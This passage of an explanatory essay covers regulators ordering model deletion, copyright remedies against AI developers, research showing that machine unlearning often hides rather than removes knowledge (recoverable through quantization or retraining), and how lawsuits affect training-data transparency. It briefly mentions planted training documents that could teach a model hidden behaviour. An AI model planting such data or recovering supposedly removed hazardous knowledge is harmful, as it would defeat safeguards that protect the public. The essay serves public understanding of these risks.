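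The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further by requiring companies to delete models. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos after users closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had built from them. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar requirement in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

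These orders show that a US agency can make a company destroy a model because of how it got the data. But the companies agreed to them, the models were small and specialised, and the cases concerned privacy and consumer protection, not copyright. The FTC does not appear to have ordered a company to destroy a large language model.

A copyright owner would have to rely on a different power, the US courts' ability to order the destruction of infringing copies. The New York Times asked for this in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, including for models that incorporate its articles. The request depends on whether a model contains copies of the works it learned from, and the London and Munich courts disagreed about that. Even a judge who decided that a model does contain copies might hesitate to have it destroyed for memorising some newspaper articles when millions of people use it. Damages and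 an output filter would usually be a more proportionate remedy.

### Does unlearning work?

Unlearning means changing a finished model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain material. One simple method continues training but adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less likely instead of more likely. If unlearning worked reliably, a court could order the removal of one novel from a model without requiring the whole model to be destroyed.

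In an early experiment, *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights forget the Harry Potter books, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. The model then seemed unfamiliar with the books, but more thorough tests by Lynch, Guo and colleagues in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) showed that it answered Harry Potter questions about as well as the original model.

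Later tests suggest that many methods hide knowledge instead of removing it:

- Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight methods on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most reduced word-for-word copying, but they often damaged the model's general abilities and coped badly with repeated requests.
- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded off the weights of unlearned models, a common way to save memory. For methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models had kept 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after it.
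- Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and then asked about the others. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, which they could not have done if the other facts had really gone.

These tests used small models and methods from 2024, so newer methods may do better. How much the failures matter also depends on why the data is being removed. An author mainly wants the model to stop reproducing her book, so reducing word-for-word copying may be enough. It is not enough for someone whose medical history is in the weights, or for a developer trying to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, particularly if anyone can download and retrain the model.

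Leaving material out of the training data works better than trying to remove it from the model later, as O'Brien and colleagues found with hazardous biology. A refusal that a developer respects before training is therefore worth much more than a removal request afterwards.

### Do lawsuits make developers more secretive?

Some researchers blame copyright lawsuits for developers' silence about their training data. That silence also makes it harder for outsiders to check models for safety problems. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, a research group behind the Common Pile, wrote in 2025 that the lawsuits had not meaningfully changed where companies get their data but had drastically reduced transparency. She added that researchers at some companies had said lawsuits kept them from publishing work on data.

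Meta's experience shows why a company might stop disclosing its training data. Its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source. Book authors cited that paper when they sued Meta in July. Later that month, Meta released Llama 2 and described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The timing fits the idea that legal risk discourages disclosure, although a company would hardly have changed its policy in days because of one lawsuit.

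Companies have reasons besides lawsuits to stay silent about their training data, such as protecting trade secrets. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld all details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, before book authors and newspapers began to sue it. Legal risk may have played some part, since programmers had already sued over its coding tool. Chinese developers face far fewer copyright suits from Western publishers, yet the AI Accountability Lab found an EU training summary from only one of them.

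Lawsuits have revealed most of what the public knows about AI developers' use of pirated books, including the size of Anthropic's library and the details of Meta's downloads. Neither company would probably have published this information. For web data, most public knowledge about C4, Common Crawl and how developers filter them comes from papers that researchers published voluntarily. The summaries that disclosure laws require have added little.

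Both effects can therefore be real, but they concern different information. Plaintiffs search for their own works, and much of what they find stays confidential. They have little reason to look for hazardous biological information or planted documents that could teach a model hidden behaviour. Safety researchers would learn more from a searchable training set, such as Olmo's, than from a list of pirated novels.

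Starbuck's case could be an exception, because it concerns how Google shaped its model's behaviour and not just what it copied. If the case reaches discovery, Google may have to hand over internal records about how it shaped that behaviour, though a settlement could keep them private.
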